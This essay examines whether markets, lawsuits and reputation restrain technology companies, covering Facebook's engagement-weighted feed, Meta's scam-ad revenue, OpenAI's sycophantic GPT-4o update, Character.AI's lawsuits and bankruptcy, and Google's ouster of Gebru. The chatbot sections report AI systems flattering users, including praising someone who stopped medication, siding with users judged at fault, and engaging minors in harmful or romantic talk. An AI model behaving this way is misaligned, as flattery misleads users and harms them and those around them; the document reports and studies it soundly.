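| Comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same point values for likes and reactions but 30 points for any "significant" comment. They say Facebook used the points internally to measure whether the new feed was succeeding. Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It had some evidence for this approach. According to a CNN report carried by the local station KEYT, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and learned that they cared more about whom they interacted with than how.

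Suppose the system is comparing a friend's holiday photo with an article that will probably make the user angry. This example uses invented probabilities and leaves out the multipliers.

| Action | Weight | Photograph | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| "Love" or "angry" reaction | 5 | 4% | 10% |
| Comment | 15 | 2% | 8% |
| Reshare | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.90 | 1.95 |

The user is eight times as likely to like the photograph, but the article scores more than twice as high and appears first. Comments contribute 1.20 of the article's 1.95 points, and an angry comment counts as much as a friendly one. The order depends on numbers that users could not see, such as the multiplier for interactions with friends. If that multiplier were above about 2.2, the photograph would appear first, which is closer to what Zuckerberg had promised.

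### What the researchers found and what Facebook changed

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had a financial reason to complain because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. They concluded in internal memos that the heavy weight the news feed gave to reshared material amplified angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

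Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new feed. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are weaker evidence than the researchers' measurements, because politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. In November 2019 a researcher wrote that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic political posts and health misinformation.

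The change also did some good. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but the company's tests in August 2018 indicated that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

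The researchers proposed several fixes. One was to show fewer "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Another was to reduce "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), the part of the score that ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests on political and health posts indicated that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

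Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other kinds of content. In an internal memo in April 2020, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but had a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was Facebook's measure of engagement, so the company would reduce the spread of false and divisive posts only if that measure did not fall noticeably.

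Facebook used stronger measures where it feared violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, describes a month-long test in countries the company considered at risk, excluding the United States. One percent of users there would keep the normal feed. Another 3 percent would get one of three changes: a limit on how fast reshares could spread, a lower rank for deep reshares, or the removal of the downstream score from all content. Staff wanted changes that did not depend on judging individual posts, partly because the software that identified political content missed much of it in many of these countries, so the fix Facebook had adopted for political posts would have worked poorly there. An employee commented that ranking deep reshares lower had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

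Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry reaction, from 5 points to 1.5 by January 2020 and to zero that September. This was a real concession to its researchers, but in the example above the article's score falls only to 1.60 and then to 1.45, and it still ranks above the photograph. With the angry reaction at zero, the weight of a comment would have to fall from 15 to below 6 for the photograph to rank first. Facebook revised other parts of the score in 2020, so we cannot infer from the example how the real feed behaved after the cut.

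In August 2021, more than a year after the meeting Stepanov described, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. By then, protesters who disputed the 2020 election had used Facebook to organise before the attack on the US Capitol, and the company had faced months of criticism for it.

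### Haugen's documents and the company's reply

We know about these decisions because Frances Haugen, a product manager, took thousands of pages of internal documents with her when she left Facebook in 2021. The Journal published the first reports in September. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October that Facebook put "astronomical profits before people". Seventeen American news organisations then studied redacted copies of the documents, which her lawyers had given to Congress.

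Facebook said the documents gave a false picture. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2021), it called them "a curated selection out of millions of documents". Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused reporters of cherry-picking in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He argued that some fixes do more harm than the problem they address, so declining a researcher's idea is not the same as ignoring research. Zuckerberg told investors on a call that the hard choices were mainly between social values such as free expression and safety, and not about the business (Vanian, 2021, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*).

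A former employee who had worked on these problems partly agreed, explaining in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many of the documents were posts on an internal message board, where anyone could comment on anything, often without knowing much about it. With the names removed, a reader cannot easily tell an expert's analysis from a passing thought. One much-quoted document, a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", fits this description. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that other employees disagreed with it in the comments.

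Stepanov ran the team that made the proposal, and her memo describes her own meeting with Zuckerberg. It is still one person's account, but the reason she gives is about engagement, not free expression. Clegg's reply does not mention the meeting.

In a post reported in *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims* (Milmo, 2021), Zuckerberg also argued that pushing angry content for profit would be "deeply illogical", since Facebook earns its money from advertisers, who do not want to appear beside such content. This is the argument that customers, in this case advertisers, restrain a company. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers paused their spending to protest hate speech on Facebook, yet its revenue for the year still rose by about a fifth. Facebook had millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses with few other ways to reach buyers as cheaply. Facebook warned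 investors in its financial filings that a fall in engagement could seriously harm revenue.

### Does the feed make people more hostile?

The internal research showed that Facebook's staff believed the feed rewarded hostility, but not whether it made the public more hostile. Zuckerberg pointed out that American political polarisation began rising before he was born, and the best early experiments gave him some support.

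Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting users. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, that it could not censor findings, and that the academics had the final say on what they wrote. But Meta funded the work, and 12 of the best-known paper's authors came from the company, according to UCD, the Irish university where one of the paper's critics works.

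*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time than the average American user, while those who lost it spent 37 percent more, so the change reduced their time by about a fifth. People with the chronological feed saw 43 percent less uncivil content on Facebook but 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, did not change measurably.

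In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the result for untrustworthy sources. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was stricter than usual, and their paper did not mention the changes. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during the emergency period.

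In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 41 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24 percent throughout, the ordinary ranked feed would have been only roughly 22 percent lower than the chronological one. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes affected only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The criticism undermines the idea that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, though it does not overturn the finding about attitudes. It also makes the company's record look worse in one respect, because Meta evidently knew how to reduce such content and later withdrew the changes. Some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

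A chronological feed is also a poor substitute for the repairs that Facebook's researchers wanted. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued against it because it shows users everything from hyperactive posters and less of what they like. Another of the 2020 experiments came closer to the researchers' proposals by removing reshared posts. Participants saw 31 percent less content from untrustworthy sources and less than half as much political news. They clicked and reacted less and knew less about the news, and their polarisation did not change significantly. Clegg was right, then, that a repair can have drawbacks for users as well as for the company.

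None of these experiments could test the effect that publishers and parties had described. If a party writes angrier posts because the feed rewards them, changing the feed for a few thousand volunteers does not give the party a reason to stop. The volunteers still see posts written for everyone else's feed. To measure the effect, Facebook would have to change the feed for a whole country and watch what publishers and parties did.

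Later researchers tested other rankings without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on the screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind with 1,256 users of X in summer 2024, which left the feed unchanged for the first three days. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

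Piccardi and colleagues published *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* in *Science* in November 2025. In their experiment, participants who saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading their feed, though not in the survey afterwards. Neither change to the feed had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. The experiment was short, however, and the warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 4 degrees.

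In the largest test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to the normal feed or one of five alternatives for six months. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes about them, and the last added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

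Stray and colleagues conclude that such feeds need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. This is true of X, where people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer, but on Facebook they spent 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day less. The trade-off that Zuckerberg worried about in 2020 may therefore have been real, though small. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and far fewer people answered the last survey than the first. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because people who write posts would have different incentives.

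The effects in these experiments are much smaller than Facebook's harshest critics would suggest. But a small change in a few thousand people could still matter across nearly three billion users. More hostile politics also affects some people who do not use Facebook at all, and Facebook's measures of engagement do not capture their losses.

### Revenue from scam advertisements

Fraud is easier to judge than a divisive feed, because the victims lose money and Meta's own rules forbid it. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, who had co-written the Journal's report on the feed, reported for Reuters on another set of internal Meta documents. In late 2024 the company had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with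 clear signs of fraud.

According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to discourage them, and so earned more from those who still bought ads. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers reportedly could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million.

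Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. It was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from those that carried the most legal risk, and staff wrote that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In the two-firm example, a charge deters a harmful choice only if it is larger than the gain, and by the staff's estimate these fines would be smaller.

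Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The documents set a target of cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. If Stone is right about the limit, the evidence that managers held back enforcement is weaker, but the comparison between fines and revenue is unaffected.

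### The 2026 trials over harm to young users

Haugen's documents also included research on how Instagram, which Meta owns, affected teenage girls. State attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, and families, school districts and states later sued Meta and other platforms. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers focused on product design, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

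K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first of the families' cases to reach a jury. She said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of each award was 70 percent, or $2.1 million.

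A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

Meta can easily afford these sums. It made a profit of $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2021, as Vanian reported, so even the New Mexico penalty is less than four days' profit at that rate. The Los Angeles case matters more as a test for thousands of similar claims, which could become expensive if juries keep reaching the same conclusion. New Mexico also asked for court orders that would make Meta change its products, for instance by checking users' ages effectively. Meta could lose some of its youngest users under such an order, along with the engagement it was reluctant to give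 up in 2020.

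## Chatbots trained to please their users

Facebook employees chose how many points a comment added to a post's score. A chatbot company can go further and train the system itself on users' reactions, so that it learns to write what they approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a signal to ChatGPT's training and released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree too much "sycophancy".

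### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Staff first train it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, the training system scores the answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that scored well. The scores combine several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. Staff decide how much weight each signal gets.

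The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model for its opinion of a bad business plan, and the model produces two answers, one frank and one flattering.

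| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The frank answer scores higher as long as approval counts for less than 25 percent of the total. Above that, training rewards the flattering answer. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. Because training repeats the comparison over many prompts, a modest change in the weight given to approval can change how the model usually behaves.

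OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and its automatic tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not its advice was good.

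Some expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but new models did not have to pass a test for it.

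OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

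OpenAI's quick correction, which no law required, supports the claim that customers and reputation restrain companies. The correction was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and lost little by going back to it. The flattery was also crude enough for users to notice and mock.

### Experiments on less obvious flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery that users are less likely to notice. They first gave 11,587 prompts about personal matters to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some prompts were general requests for advice. Others came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the author in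 51 percent of them. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, though its figures suggest that this means percentage points. On the general requests, for instance, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models tested were of GPT-4o's generation, so current ones may do better or worse.

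Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had found the person at fault, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made flattering or critical. The table shows how the flattering version changed the average ratings.

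| | First imagined dilemma study | Second imagined dilemma study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. The effect was not weakened by a neutral tone or by telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written.

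Even so, participants preferred the flattering versions. They rated the answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them, but it seems they do not always recognise the flattery.

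The experiments measured only what people said they would do after a single conversation, and the real conflicts were fairly minor. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise.

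### Why a market can reward flattery

The usual argument for market discipline depends on buyers refusing a product that harms them if they are able to judge it. Chatbot users can read everything a chatbot writes, but many mistake the harmful part for quality. Publishing more safety information might therefore help less with chatbots than it did with face analysis software, whose buyers had no reason to want its mistakes.

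If users return to a flattering chatbot more often, the difference compounds. Suppose a frank chatbot keeps 70 percent of its users each month, and a flattering one keeps 13 percent more, or about 79 percent. After six months, the flattering chatbot will have kept roughly twice as large a share of its original users. The participants only said what they intended to do, so real differences may be much smaller. But a company that compares versions by how often people return, and always releases the winner, will drift towards flattery even if the differences are small.

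Some of the harm also falls on people who don't use the chatbot. A friend or partner who never gets an apology after a quarrel, for example, can't rate the chatbot or cancel the subscription. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they recommend that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. Cheng told Mountain View Voice (2026) that companies could build a chatbot that doesn't flatter, for example by having it decline to answer questions about personal relationships.

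OpenAI's later decisions give evidence on both sides. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

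So the company was willing to reduce flattery against the wishes of some customers, but it made concessions to paying ones. Other customers probably wanted less flattery. A business that uses a model to check software or contracts loses money if the model praises bad work, and such customers have become very important to AI companies. The incentive to flatter is likely to be strongest in products that people use for companionship.

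### Character.AI and the deaths of young users

Character.AI, one such product, let people create chatbots with invented personalities or ones borrowed from fiction, and talk to them for as long as they liked. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, which had declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Shazeer later said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Concern for its reputation restrained Google, but the two engineers released a similar product through a start-up that had no established reputation to protect. In August 2024, Google rehired them both and licensed the start-up's technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion.

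Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had suffered a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She argued that the company had designed the product to make children dependent on it and had released it without adequate protection. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York later sued too. The Colorado case concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died in November 2023.

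Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Setzer's death. It began directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, and later gave under-18s a more restricted model. Google said it was a separate company and had no part in designing the product. No jury has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths, and a suicide rarely has a single cause.

The companies also asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. They compared it to films, music and video games, whose makers have usually defeated claims of this kind. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to accept this argument at such an early stage, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned design defects, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather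 than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech, but the company now had to expect a trial.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The ban took effect 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Earlier safeguards had apparently achieved little. In a test that two child-safety groups published in September 2025, adults posing as teenagers recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation. The testers set out to find problems, so the count does not measure how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them, but the restricted model could still produce them.

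Liability probably helped bring about the ban, though we can't separate its effect from that of other pressures. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and two weeks before the announcement California had passed a law that lets people sue the makers of such chatbots for neglecting certain safeguards. There is much less evidence that customers demanded the change, and many of the teenagers who used the product objected to losing it.

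In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the cases from all four states. They did not disclose the terms. Because Garcia's suit did not go to trial, it could not produce a final ruling on free speech.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but this does not prove that harmful companies eventually fail. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it attributed its collapse to high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, found that legal costs had contributed, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them.

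The figures support Koebler. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises Koebler's report on the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that level of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Employees had left because they doubted the company would survive, which is a different reason from objecting to its product.

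PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion chatbot apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter three years earlier, so the market had not turned against such chatbots in general. Character.AI failed mainly because its users paid too little to cover the cost of running their conversations. A cheaper model with the same effect on teenagers might have kept the company in business.

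Bankruptcy also makes liability less effective. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, so anyone with a new claim would have had to compete with its other creditors. Its founders had left for Google more than two years before the bankruptcy filing, and liability deters a company best when the people who make the risky decisions expect to be there to pay damages. Google's part in the settlements may still have made it more careful about deals like the one with Character.AI.

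Character.AI's main remaining assets included its users' conversations. State attorneys general told the court that the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale, and *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

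Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is in cash. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Disney will pay another $20 million, mostly for a licence to use some of the company's technology. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. It plans to keep the chatbots running if the court, which will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, approves it.

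### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Character.AI was a small company that was losing money, so its record may be weak evidence of how large companies behave. Meta was much larger and had far more to lose. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example of an acceptable reply, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

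Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. It also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Zuckerberg had earlier complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." The day after the report appeared, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls.

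Reputational pressure worked much faster here than liability had against Character.AI. Meta withdrew the passages within weeks of a reporter's questions, but only because someone had leaked the document. Parents could not have objected to rules they had never seen, and the staff whose job was to object had approved them. The rules were also easy to give up, since few adults would want a company to defend them. Suspending the characters for teenagers was a larger concession. Meta took five months to make it, and by then it was facing a trial.

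### Suits against OpenAI and the safeguards that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, arguing that the company had designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and had rushed its safety tests. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The Raines' lawyer answered that the chatbot had responded as its makers designed it to.

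OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025 it published some of the few available measurements of how well such safeguards work. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared answers found 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

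These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and better answers in a test do not show that fewer people come to harm. The company also estimated that each week 0.15 percent of its users have a conversation that includes explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people a week.

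## Google's dismissed ethics researchers and the power of ethics staff

Technology companies employ people to look for harm in their products before a court or a journalist finds it. If a company's principles restrain it, we would expect these employees to apply them. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the 2018 audit of face analysis software, and Margaret Mitchell led one of the best-known teams of this kind at Google. By the end of February 2021 neither worked there, after a dispute that began with a research paper.

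Google promised in its AI Principles of June 2018 to build "socially beneficial" AI, and it told the public that its scientists had "substantial" freedom. Neither statement covered what would happen if research embarrassed the company, and nobody outside Google could enforce either one.

### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed research on the risks of large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. It included no new experiments. The subject was commercially important to Google because its search engine used one such model, BERT.

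They began with energy, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person accounts for in 57 years. A single training run for BERT needed roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also described an externality, asking whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the effects of climate change when nobody was building similar models in their languages.

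They also argued that developers were collecting more text than they could check. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, which would have removed pornography but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and her co-authors recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

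Their other two concerns were that ever larger models drew effort away from other research, and that readers would read meaning into fluent text. They argued that a language model strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot. That claim has held up least well, given what language models can now do, but Google's public objections were about energy and bias.

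### The order to withdraw it

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the paper in October 2020 and told Gebru he would learn from reading it. The paper passed internal review, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, gave Gebru until the day after Thanksgiving to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues.

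Kacholia let Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read Gebru the reviewers' objections but not send them to her. According to Gebru's notes, the reviewers said the paper treated its subject "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. They asked for no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

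On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was in a stable position. She also emailed an internal list for women in the research division, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the list.

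Google says Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. CNN's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* (2021) reports that she later clarified nobody had explicitly told her she was fired. But the two sides agree on most of the facts. She said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and chose the date. It is harder to explain why the company gave the authors no chance to revise.

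Dean gave Google's reasons in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that reviewers received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy, since Google engineers, including Dean, recalculated the 284-tonne estimate in 2021 as about 3 tonnes. But they published this after the dispute, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it. Google could also reasonably object to a manager telling hundreds of colleagues to give up on its diversity work.

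Gebru's colleagues disputed much of this. In a letter described in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), they said that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper, that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, and that the authors still had more than a month to make changes. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references in the draft and found that it did mention some work on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

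Missing references justify asking for revisions, but they are a weak reason to order a withdrawal. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. Some employees thought Google was protecting a profitable technology, while others suspected a turf war with teams that worked more closely with the company's product managers.

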